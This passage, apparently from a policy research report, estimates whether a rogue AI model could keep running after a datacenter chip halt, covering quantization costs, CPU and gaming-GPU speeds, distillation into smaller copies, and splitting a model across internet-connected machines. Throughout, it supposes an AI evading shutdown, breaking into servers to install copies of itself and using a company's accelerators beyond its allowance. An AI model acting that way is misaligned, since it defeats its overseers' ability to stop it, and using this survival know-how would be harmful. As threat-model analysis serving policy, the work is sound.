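The CPU in the example would gain almost nothing from combining requests. At 2 trillion operations per second and 461 GB/s, it can do a little over 4 operations for each byte it reads, and a single request uses nearly all of them. CPUs running well-optimised code can do about 50 operations per byte by Wang and colleagues' estimate, which leaves capacity for more requests, but in a mixture-of-experts model two requests mostly need different experts. If Kimi-K2.5's router chose at random, two tokens would share on average only one-sixth of an expert per layer, so the processor would have to read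 nearly twice as much expert data for two requests as for one. Accelerator operators avoid this problem by combining hundreds or thousands of requests, so that every expert has several tokens to process.

Wang and colleagues saw this limit on a server with two CPUs and gaming GPUs. Two simultaneous requests raised total output by 56%, but six raised it by only 61%. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HiNa-MoE*, compared an Intel Xeon with a workstation GPU on the expert layers of a smaller model, Mixtral-8x7B. The CPU remained competitive for small and moderate batches, but the GPU outperformed it on larger ones. A chip halt would therefore reduce the number of tasks a model can do at once far more than it would slow a single copy.

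### How quantization works

Quantization raises the writing ceiling in the same proportion as it shrinks the file:

| Bits per parameter | File size | Data read per token | Writing ceiling at 461 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 64 GB | 7 tokens per second |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 32 GB | 14 tokens per second |
| 4 | 500 GB | 16 GB | 29 tokens per second |
| 3 | 375 GB | 12 GB | 38 tokens per second |
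| 2 | 250 GB | 8 GB | 58 tokens per second |

Reading long inputs speeds up much less, because the number of operations stays the same.

The basic method is to scale and round. Suppose a block of 32 parameters has values between −0.7 and 0.7. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, say from −8 to 7. The software chooses a scale of 0.1, divides every parameter by it and rounds to the nearest whole number. A parameter of 0.234 becomes 2.34 and then 2. When the model runs, the processor multiplies the 2 by the scale and gets 0.2, so the error is 0.034. The file also has to store each block's scale. If a scale takes 16 bits, it adds half a bit per parameter, so a "4-bit" file uses 4.5 bits per parameter.

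Rounding errors do more damage in some parameters than in others. To identify these parameters, the software can run sample text through the model, a step called calibration. GPTQ, a method from 2022, rounds the parameters a few at a time and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to offset the error. AWQ, from 2023, finds parameters that multiply unusually large inputs and scales them up before rounding so they lose less precision.

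Around the same time, llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, made quantized files popular with hobbyists. Its formats mix bit widths. Q4_K_M, for example, stores most of an expert's parameters at about 4 bits and the more sensitive ones at about 6. Kimi-K2.5 in this format averages 4.84 bits per parameter and takes up about 620 GB, so the example model's 500 GB is somewhat low for a file of this type.

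### What quantization costs in ability

Models lose almost no performance at 8 bits. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on customer-service tasks that required using software tools over many turns. None of the models scored significantly worse at 8 bits than at 16.

At 4 bits, final scores usually hold up too. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) called 4-bit weights nearly lossless on reasoning problems but 3-bit weights risky. The best 4-bit methods lowered scores by around one percentage point. Small models lose more accuracy. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), most of the 4-bit losses on reasoning tasks were under 4 points for a 30-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model had a large drop on competition mathematics. As that paper's title suggests, quantized models can also write longer chains of reasoning, which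 offsets some of the speed they gain.

Quantizing a model to 4 bits can damage it in ways that its final benchmark score doesn't show. Jang and colleagues found no significant change in any model's task success at 4 bits. But one model, Gemma-4-31B, sometimes called tools that were not on its list even at 16 bits, and in the telecom tasks these calls rose from 19.5% of its total to 38.3% at 4 bits. The test allowed ten failed calls per task, so the model usually had time to recover. When the researchers recalculated the results with only two failures allowed, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Models that rarely made this mistake at 16 bits showed little or no such damage. An agent trying to break into a well-monitored system may not get ten attempts, so 4-bit quantization could hurt it more than ordinary benchmarks suggest.

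*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarises a study by Dong and colleagues, which found that storing a model's weights in 4 bits reduced agents' performance by 1% to 3% on tool use and workflow planning, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. However, some developers now release models with most of their parameters already stored in 4 bits, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so anyone running those files gets the model as its developer intended.

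Short tests can badly understate how much a model loses when it is quantized below 4 bits. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) compared versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a dense open-weight model, on competition mathematics and on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each. An existing 3-bit version scored 96.9% in mathematics, against 97.7% for the 16-bit original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. Most existing quantization methods calibrate on short pieces of web text, which are very different from an agent's work.

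Kim calibrated on the original model's own output in agent sessions instead. The results were much better:

| Version of Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSWE tasks solved (of 113) | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 44 | 97.7% |
| 3 bits | 47 | 98.3% |
| 2.5 bits | 46 | 96.5% |
| 2 bits | 33 | 86.0% |

The small differences in the first three rows are within the noise, since each version had one attempt per task, but the drop at 2 bits is real. If the method works as well on much larger models, which Kim did not test, the example model could shrink to about 310 GB with little loss of ability as an agent.

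*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that some models also repeated themselves at 2 bits until they used up their token allowance, without reaching an answer. The effect was mild in a 32-billion-parameter model and much stronger in one with 8 billion. This suggests that a trillion-parameter model might tolerate 2 bits better, but both models are far smaller than that.

Further training can recover much of the accuracy lost to rounding. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model rounded to 2 bits solved 4.8% of a set of mathematics problems after GPTQ, a method that involves no retraining, and 78.3% after training that accounted for the rounding. For a trillion-parameter model, such training would need accelerators, so someone would have to do it before they were disabled. Plain rounding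 to 4 bits needs only a CPU, so it could still be done afterwards.

The most extreme designs use about 1.58 bits per parameter, because each parameter can only be −1, 0 or 1. *1-bit AI Infra* (2024) introduced bitnet.cpp, a program that can run a 100-billion-parameter model of this type on a single CPU at 5 to 7 tokens per second. But developers have to train a model for this format. Just rounding an ordinary model's parameters to these values would ruin it, so bitnet.cpp would hardly help a rogue model with conventional weights.

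### Measured speeds

The calculated ceilings assume that the processor does nothing but read memory at full speed. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show how far real systems fall short. Two of the models in the table below, Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K2.5, have 1 trillion parameters or slightly more and use 32 billion per token, like the example model. The others are versions of DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, which uses 37 billion per token.

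The Intel figures come from the company's own engineers, in LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (2025). The KTransformers figures are the ones Wang and colleagues cite for its original test machine.

| Model and bits | Hardware | Ceiling from main memory (tokens/s) | Measured writing (tokens/s) | Measured reading (tokens/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
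| Kimi-K2.5, about 4.3 bits | One 16-core AMD EPYC, 614 GB/s, CPU alone | 35 | 10–13 | 20–24 | *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference* |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 bits | Two 128-core Intel Xeons, about 1,690 GB/s, CPU alone | 46 | 15 | 540 | LMSYS |
| Kimi-K2.5, about 4.3 bits | The same EPYC with a workstation GPU | 35 | 19–20 | 45–130 | *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference* |
| DeepSeek-V3, 4 bits | Two Intel Xeons, 440 GB/s, with one gaming GPU | 24 | 16 | Up to 500 | Chen and colleagues |
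| DeepSeek-R1, about 4.8 bits | Two AMD EPYCs, 1,228 GB/s, with gaming GPUs | 55 | 28 | Not given | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 bits | The same EPYCs with gaming GPUs | 33 | 21.5 | Up to 1,200 with one GPU | Wang and colleagues |
| Kimi-K2, 8 bits | The same EPYCs with gaming GPUs | 38 | 22 | Not given | Wang and colleagues |

On CPUs alone, the two systems reached roughly a third of their writing ceilings. Part of the loss comes from using two CPUs, because each has its own memory and reads the other's more slowly. On their Xeon machine, Chen and colleagues measured 220 GB/s when a CPU read its own memory and 125 GB/s when it read the other's. The cores also wait for one another within every layer. Intel's code for the expert layers reached 85% of the memory's peak bandwidth, so most of the shortfall in Intel's system must come from other work, such as attention and coordination.

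Software makes a large difference to speed. On Intel's test server, llama.cpp took 24.5 seconds to read a 1,024-token input, while the optimised program took 1.9. Llama.cpp also wrote less than half as fast. ServeTheHome's *Running the Deepseek-R1 671B Model at FP16 Fidelity Alongside Virtualized Workloads* describes a server with two large AMD CPUs that wrote about 1.9 tokens per second at 16 bits after some tuning. The speed fell to about 0.1 when the work was poorly matched to the memory layout. A rogue model on an unfamiliar server would need to get these settings right, but the fast programs are free and public, and current models are good at configuring software.

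Reading long inputs took at least as long as the arithmetic predicts. On the 16-core EPYC, Kimi-K2.5 read short inputs at about 22 tokens per second, or 1.4 trillion operations per second. A slightly larger version of the model took 44 minutes to read a 16,000-token input, or about 6 tokens per second, and its writing slowed to 2.4 tokens per second. At that reading speed, 100,000 tokens would take four and a half hours. Because of the cache, the CPU had to read only 356 new tokens for the next request, which took under two minutes.

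Adding one gaming GPU removes most of the delay in reading long inputs, and gaming GPUs keep working in a full halt. The card's memory is much too small to hold the model, so Wang and colleagues' system keeps the weights in main memory and streams each layer's experts to the card while it is still working on the previous ones. The system transfers each expert once and uses it for thousands of tokens. One RTX 5090 could read a 32,000-token input within 30 seconds this way. If it kept up its top speed of 1,200 tokens per second, it would read 100,000 tokens in about 83 seconds, compared with 53 minutes in the CPU calculation.

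The GPU helps with writing too, because it can take over attention and the parameters that every token uses. It reads the data for both from its own faster memory, so the ceilings in the table are only a rough guide for the mixed systems, which reached between half and two-thirds of them. The mixed systems also handled long histories better. Wang and colleagues' 4-bit DeepSeek-R1 still wrote 19 tokens per second after 128,000 tokens of input.

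If the example model reached a third of its ceiling on the twelve-channel server, it would write about 10 tokens per second, or about 450 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. With a gaming GPU added, 15 or more tokens per second seems realistic.

Larger models can still run, but more slowly. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a user who loaded a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, compressed to about 2 bits per parameter, on a machine with 768 GB of main memory and two RTX 5090s. The model processed 50 to 70 input tokens per second and generated about 4. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need 1,400 GB, more than the machine could hold, so someone with only one such server would have to accept the 2-bit version's loss of accuracy or find a second machine.

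## Which models fit on consumer machines, and how many such machines exist

Few people own a machine with 768 GB of memory. Most consumer devices have between 8 and 32 GB, which is far too little for the example model but enough for many smaller ones.

The table gives the typical memory and bandwidth of devices sold in 2025 and 2026. The last column assumes 4 bits per parameter and leaves some memory free for the operating system and the model's cache.

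| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8–16 GB | 50–85 GB/s | About 4 to 10 billion parameters |
| Ordinary laptop | 16–32 GB | 90–135 GB/s | About 14 to 35 billion |
| Gaming GPU | 8–32 GB | 270–1,800 GB/s | About 8 to 40 billion |
| Desktop with large shared memory | 64–128 GB, in rare cases up to 512 GB | 250–820 GB/s | About 80 to 200 billion, in rare cases more |

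### Phones and ordinary laptops

A model with 4 billion parameters takes up a little over 2 GB at 4 bits, so a recent phone can hold it and generate at most about 30 tokens per second. Some models that run on phones do a single job. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a network connection.

General-purpose models of this size can do well on exams. According to data collected by the research organisation Epoch AI, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, from August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models in the world in October 2024, scored 60%. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and Claude 77%.

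The newest open-weight model for laptops is Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, announced on 4 December (merve and Yakefu, 2026, *Welcome Qwen 4*). It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, a laptop has to read 1.5 GB per token, so one with 90 GB/s of memory bandwidth could generate up to 60 tokens per second.

The memory needs of Qwen4-35B-A3B are less clear, because the Qwen download page lists 57 billion parameters. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* explains that about 20 billion of these are n-gram embeddings, which are lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, and 2 billion are for predicting several tokens at once. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole file would need about 28 GB, nearly all the memory of a 32 GB laptop. The model needs only a few table entries for each token, so software could in principle leave the tables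 on the storage drive and keep the other 18 GB or so in memory.

Phones and many new laptops also have a small accelerator, usually called a neural processing unit. Microsoft requires one that can do at least 40 trillion operations per second in laptops branded as Copilot+ PCs. That is a peak figure for low-precision arithmetic, but it is 20 times the rate assumed earlier for a server CPU without matrix units. These accelerators mainly help a model process long inputs. They hardly speed up generating text, because they share the device's main memory. A halt aimed at datacenters would not disable them.

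### Gaming GPUs and large desktops

Gaming GPUs have much faster memory but not much more of it. The best-known model for them in 2026 is Qwen3.8-27B, the dense model that Kim used to test quantization. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* puts its 4-bit weights at around 17 GB, so it fits on cards with 24 GB or more, such as the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090. The 5090 reads its memory at 1.8 TB/s, so it could generate up to about 105 tokens per second, compared with about 5 on an ordinary laptop with enough memory.

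How well the model scores depends on the test. In August 2026 it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used average of benchmarks. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this was one point behind GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). The index has since switched to other tests. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model a score of 20 on the current version, still well above the median of 11 for open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters.

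The individual results vary even more. Qwen3.8-27B scores 90.5% on GPQA Diamond and 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, but only 5.6% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0. On that newer test, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's largest open-weight model, scores 65.7% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 58.2%, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome. The test settings may have differed, but that would hardly explain a twelvefold gap. A rogue model would have to do long command-line tasks to break into servers and install copies of itself, so this gap probably matters more than the exam scores.

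Some desktops have 64 GB or more of memory shared between the CPU and GPU. Tom's Hardware tested three: Nvidia's DGX Spark, AMD's Ryzen AI Halo and Apple's Mac Studio. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter from August 2026, treats 128 GB as the practical ceiling for a single consumer machine and predicts that this ceiling will last at least until the end of the year. Apple has sold Mac Studios with up to 512 GB, but they are expensive and rare.

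The extra memory does not necessarily allow a more capable model. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a score of 42 to both the dense Qwen3.5-27B and a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, which has 122 billion parameters and uses 10 billion per token. The larger model suits these desktops because it generates text faster. On a DGX Spark, with about 270 GB/s of memory bandwidth, it can generate at most about 55 tokens per second, compared with 16 for a dense model with a 17 GB file.

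Larger models tend to recall more facts. Artificial Analysis found that models with fewer than 32 billion parameters approached GPT-5 in reasoning but still recalled fewer facts, and that longer reasoning could not close this gap. A model can look up many of the facts it lacks, but only with internet access.

### How long frontier performance takes to reach a gaming GPU

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that could run on a single gaming GPU matched the best publicly available models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier.

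Epoch first worked out the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card of the time. The card has to hold the model's weights at 4 bits, the cache and about 2 GB of other data. An RTX 4090 could hold 13.6 GB of weights and 6.6 GB of cache on top of that 2 GB, so it could run a model of up to about 27 billion parameters. The limit for the RTX 5090 was about 40 billion.

The researchers then collected the scores of the best open-weight models within these limits, and of the best models overall, on four measures. For each measure they fitted one straight line to the consumer models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores. The lag is the average distance between the two lines:

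| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, a ranking by users' preferences | 12.4 months |

Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggests the same.

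Epoch's calculation is also based on a cache of only 8,000 tokens. The cache would grow to about 15 GB at 20,000 tokens. The coding agents described earlier typically had histories of 119,000 tokens, which would need almost 100 GB at the same rate, more than any gaming card has. Newer models store the cache more compactly. Qwen4-35B-A3B, for example, uses forms of attention that shrink it on long inputs.

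Epoch counted only models that fit entirely in the GPU's memory, which may make the lag look longer than it is. An owner can run a larger model by keeping part of it in main memory, though it will run more slowly.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that lists its work on the subject, shows no later estimate for gaming GPUs. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, allows a rough update. The best model in March 2025 scored 144.6. In February 2026 a hosted Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9, so the lag was about 11 months. The confidence interval for the second score is 141 to 151. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so that range equals about nine months of progress, and the true lag could be considerably shorter or longer.

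### How far the best open-weight models trail

Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier than those limited to consumer machines. For each major open-weight release, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the date when a public closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

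On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. Several earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind when their weights came out. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the most advanced models in existence is probably larger.

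Other measurements give similar gaps. In May 2026, Epoch used its own index and put the average gap at four months. Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The gap is wider on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the private results probably better predict how models perform on unfamiliar work.

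Hacking skill is especially relevant for a rogue model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Epoch estimated a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

The best open-weight models do not fit on ordinary consumer machines. Anyone can download Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro, but few people could run it at home. Its download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1,400 GB, about eleven times the memory of a 128 GB desktop.

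Small models may catch up with today's large open-weight ones. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this estimate conservative. On the index that Willison cited, Qwen3.8-27B nearly matched GLM-5.2 in August 2026, but its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggests that small models will take longer to match all of GLM-5.2's abilities.

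### Why a rogue model may not fit

These lags compare the abilities of different models, but a rogue model is a particular file that has to fit on the machine. A gaming GPU can run a smaller model that is about as capable as last year's best, but it cannot run last year's best model itself, even years later. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the example model is about twice the size of a 128 GB desktop's memory. A Mac Studio with 512 GB could hold the 310 GB version and generate at most about 80 tokens per second.

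Closed frontier models may be larger than the example model. Epoch lists GPT-4, from 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed, and gives no size for its successors. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computation as Kimi-K2.5, but labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. We can't infer GPT-5's size from this estimate, because the extra computation could have gone into more parameters, more text or longer training on reasoning.

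If today's closed models are about as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, they also would not fit at 4 bits on the 768 GB server described earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so even a CPU server with enough memory and the same bandwidth could generate at most about 9 tokens per second.

A rogue model that is too large for consumer machines could try to make a smaller version of itself. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large model's answers and reasoning by training on text the large model has written. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning written by its R1 model. In Epoch's data, the original Qwen model scores 47% on GPQA Diamond and the distilled version scores 62%.

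Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 27-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Thirty-two H100s, each performing 400 trillion operations per second, would need about 18 hours, plus the time to write the training text. A rogue model with access to a company's accelerators could plausibly train such a model before a halt, but doing so afterwards would be much harder.

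The smaller version would lose some ability. OpenAI sells reduced versions of its models, although it does not publish their sizes or say exactly how it makes them. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.4 scored 156.1, its mini version 148.7 and its nano version 146.2. At the frontier's recent pace, the mini version's loss equals about six months of progress and the nano version's about eight. Judging by Qwen3.8-27B, the smaller version would lose the most ability in long command-line tasks and the recall of facts, both of which a rogue agent needs. The agent would also have to ensure that the smaller model kept the agent's goals, which developers cannot yet do reliably.

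### How many machines could hold each size

*Epoch AI's top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes open models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people. That may be true of the smallest models, since manufacturers ship about 1.2 billion phones a year. Far fewer people own a machine that could hold a model with 30 billion parameters.

Public shipment figures rarely include memory size, so the best available guide is Valve's hardware survey of users of Steam, its PC gaming service. In 2025, about 40% of participating computers had at least 32 GB of main memory, about 4% had at least 64 GB, and about 2% had a graphics card with at least 24 GB. Steam had 132 million monthly users in 2021, the last year for which Valve gave a figure. Applied to that number, the 2025 shares correspond to about 53 million, 5 million and 2.6 million computers.

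The true totals are higher, because Steam has grown and many people do not use it. Well over a billion PCs are in use, but office computers usually have less memory than gaming ones. The ranges below allow for this, but they are rough estimates and could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

| Model at 4 bits | Size of weights | What could hold it | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | PCs with 32 GB of main memory | 50–200 million |
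| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | Gaming GPUs with 24 GB | 3–8 million |
| 100 billion parameters | 50 GB | PCs with 64 GB of memory | 5–20 million |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | Privately owned workstations with more than 512 GB | Tens or hundreds of thousands |

Most of the PCs in the first and third rows have ordinary, slow memory, so they would run a dense model at only a few tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models would run several times faster.

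If a rogue model with 1 trillion parameters lost its accelerators, ordinary servers such as company database servers would be much more important than gaming computers and other consumer machines. Manufacturers ship more than 10 million servers a year, and owners typically keep them for about five years. If one in twenty of the servers in use has enough memory for the model, at least 2.5 million could hold it.

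### Gaming GPUs compared with datacenters

Consumer machines also have less total computing power than datacenter accelerators. If 200 million gaming GPUs are in use (about five years of sales) and the average card can do 40 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, together they would equal about 8 million H100s, each of which can do about 1,000 trillion at its peak.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold accelerators equivalent to roughly 15 million H100s, and sales have kept growing quickly. If the stock has at least doubled since then, the world's gaming GPUs together have at most about a quarter of the computing power of its datacenter accelerators. These assumptions are rough, so the real ratio could be as low as a tenth or as high as a half.

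Most of this computing power is on cards with too little memory for a 30-billion-parameter model. The 3 to 8 million cards with at least 24 GB average perhaps 130 trillion operations per second each, so together they equal 400,000 to 1 million H100s, or about 1% to 3% of the datacenter total. Someone would have to split a large model between machines to run it on the cards with less memory.

### The memory shortage

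Memory has become scarce and more expensive in 2026 because AI datacenters are buying so much of it. This affects machines that can hold large models more than most other machines, because memory makes up a large part of their price. Manufacturers also have a reason to put less memory into cheaper phones and laptops.

The shortage slows growth in the number of capable consumer machines, but people still have the ones they already own. Better software and models can also make up for the lack of new hardware. *The Hardware Stood Still* predicts that these, along with linking several cheap machines together, will bring most of the improvements in home AI over the following year. If so, the same machines will be able to run more dangerous models every year, even if no one buys more memory.

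### Can policy leave consumer machines alone?

People who want governments to halt AI development often hear that this would require monitoring every computer. The page *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* answers, "By acting soon." It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and colleagues also work.

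The argument is that training a modern AI takes many specialised chips working close together. Only a few companies make these chips, and they depend on equipment that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could therefore close the largest datacenters and stop production of the most advanced chips, and most people with ordinary laptops would not notice. According to the page, this option will not last, and a halt is already harder than it would have been in 2020 or 2023.

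The lag figures partly support this argument. Consumer machines catch up with the frontier only because developers keep training better small models on datacenter accelerators. If those accelerators stopped, progress in small models would slow sharply. Owners of gaming GPUs could still adapt existing models but could not easily train a new one that matched the frontier of a year earlier.

But the argument concerns training, and running an existing model takes far less hardware. Leaving consumer machines alone is safe only while no model that fits on them is dangerous enough to justify stopping it. Some open-weight models already have worrying abilities. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, would take up about 375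 GB at 4 bits per weight, which is too much for nearly all home computers.

If the lag of 6 to 12 months also applied to this ability, a model that runs on a single gaming GPU could do the same some time in 2027. The weak results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 make a later date more likely. Once such a model's weights were public, shutting down datacenters could not remove the copies people had downloaded, and governments would have to either tolerate those copies or monitor tens of millions of private computers.

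## Splitting one model across machines on the internet

The example model does not fit on an ordinary home computer, but it could be split across ten PCs with 64 GB of memory, at 50 GB each. All ten would keep working in a full halt. The software exists, and volunteers have used it to run large open-weight models together over the internet since 2022. How useful this would be to a rogue model depends on how fast and reliable such a group of machines can be.

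### By layers or within layers

Engineers can split a model by layers or within layers. In a split by layers, each machine holds a block of consecutive layers. Kimi-K2.5 has 61 layers, so each of ten machines would hold about six. The first machine runs the newest token through its layers and sends the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the second. The tenth machine finishes the calculation, picks the next token and sends it back to the first to repeat the process. Some groups also train models over the internet this way, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

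Splitting the model within layers gives every machine a slice of every layer. The machines all work on the same token at once, but each computes only part of the result, so they have to combine their parts, usually twice per layer, before any of them can continue. Putting different experts on different machines also means exchanging data in every layer, because the router may send a token to experts on any machine.

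If the connections are good enough, splitting each layer across machines is faster than arranging the machines in a chain, because ten machines can read ten slices of the weights at the same time. In a chain, only one machine at a time works on a given token, so extra machines add memory but no speed.

The number of exchanges matters more over the internet because each one takes longer. Splitting each layer of a 61-layer model across machines requires about 122 exchanges per token. Between computers connected by special cables, an exchange can take 50 microseconds, so all 122 take about 6 milliseconds. A message between distant cities takes about 50 milliseconds, so the 122 exchanges would take at least 6 seconds. Splitting the model between layers instead, across a chain of ten machines, requires only ten messages per token, which would take about half a second.

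*Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference on home Wi-Fi. A program that splits models within layers needed about 150 milliseconds per exchange. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, communication alone would take 24 seconds per token. The team's own program, prima.cpp, which uses a chain, took 0.67 seconds per token in total.

### How fast a chain can write

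The amount of data sent between machines is not a problem when a chain is generating text. In several models of this size, the list that passes between machines has 7,168 numbers of 2 bytes each, or about 14 KB. A 100-megabit-per-second connection can send that in about 1 millisecond.

The delay is a problem, because a faster connection does not shorten the distance. At 50 milliseconds per hop, ten hops take 500 milliseconds, including the hop back to the first machine. One copy can therefore write at most 2 tokens per second. The limit depends on how many machines it takes to hold the model:

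| Machines in the chain | Weights on each | Maximum speed at 50 ms per hop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 desktops with 128 GB | 100 GB | 4 tokens per second |
| 10 PCs with 64 GB | 50 GB | 2 tokens per second |
| 25 gaming GPUs with 24 GB | 20 GB | 0.8 tokens per second |

Computation also takes time. Ten PCs with 90 GB/s of memory bandwidth need about 0.18 seconds in total to read the 16 GB needed for one token, which lowers the speed to about 1.5 tokens per second. If the machines were only 10 milliseconds apart, the same chain could generate 3 or 4 tokens per second.

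Tests of Petals, the best-known early system for running models this way, provide direct evidence that network delay is the bottleneck. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 12 simulated servers. When they cut the bandwidth from 1 gigabit per second to 100 megabits per second, the speed stayed at 1.24 tokens per second. When they also raised the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100, the speed fell to 0.57 tokens per second.

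### Getting more out of a chain

With a single request, each of the ten PCs works less than 3% of the time. The chain can process other requests in the idle time, which raises total output but doesn't make any request faster, because each one still has to make the full trip for every token. Memory limits how many requests the chain can handle at once. At the rate given earlier, the cache for a 100,000-token history takes 13 GB, or 1.3 GB per machine, so the PCs would have room for perhaps half a dozen requests of that length.

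In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a system called BloomBee to split a 30-billion-parameter model across three GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada. With 32 requests running at once, the system generated 108 tokens per second in total, or about 3.4 per request. That would suit a model with many separate tasks, such as writing thousands of messages, but would not help an agent that has to see the result of one command before it can choose the next.

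Speculative decoding can speed up a single request. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one trip around the chain, keeping those before the first one it rejects. If it keeps four tokens per trip, the limit for ten machines rises from 2 tokens per second to 8.

*Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports speedups of up to about 2.6 times with this method. The tests used small models on machines with fast datacenter links, so they are weak evidence for the open internet. Each guess also needs its own 14 KB list, which multiplies the traffic. In BloomBee's tests with 32 requests, speculative decoding raised total output from 104 to 117 tokens per second on a very fast network but lowered it from 95 to 75 at 250 megabits per second. A single request sends much less data, so a lone agent on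 a chain would probably still benefit.

Bandwidth is the main limit when the model reads a long input. The machines can process thousands of input tokens per trip, so delay hardly matters, but they have to send a 14 KB list for every token. An input of 100,000 tokens comes to 1.4 GB on each link, which takes almost two minutes at 100 megabits per second. Home connections often upload more slowly, and at 20 megabits per second it would take nearly ten minutes. The links can work in parallel if the software sends the input in pieces. Otherwise the transfer times add up along the chain.

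Caching helps here too, because only new input tokens have to be sent between machines. The median call in the coding sessions described earlier had 875 of them, or about 12.5 MB per link, which takes one second to send at 100 megabits per second. Writing the 214 output tokens at 2 tokens per second would take another 107 seconds. The slower CPU server in the earlier calculation needed about 35 seconds for the whole call.

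### What the published systems achieved

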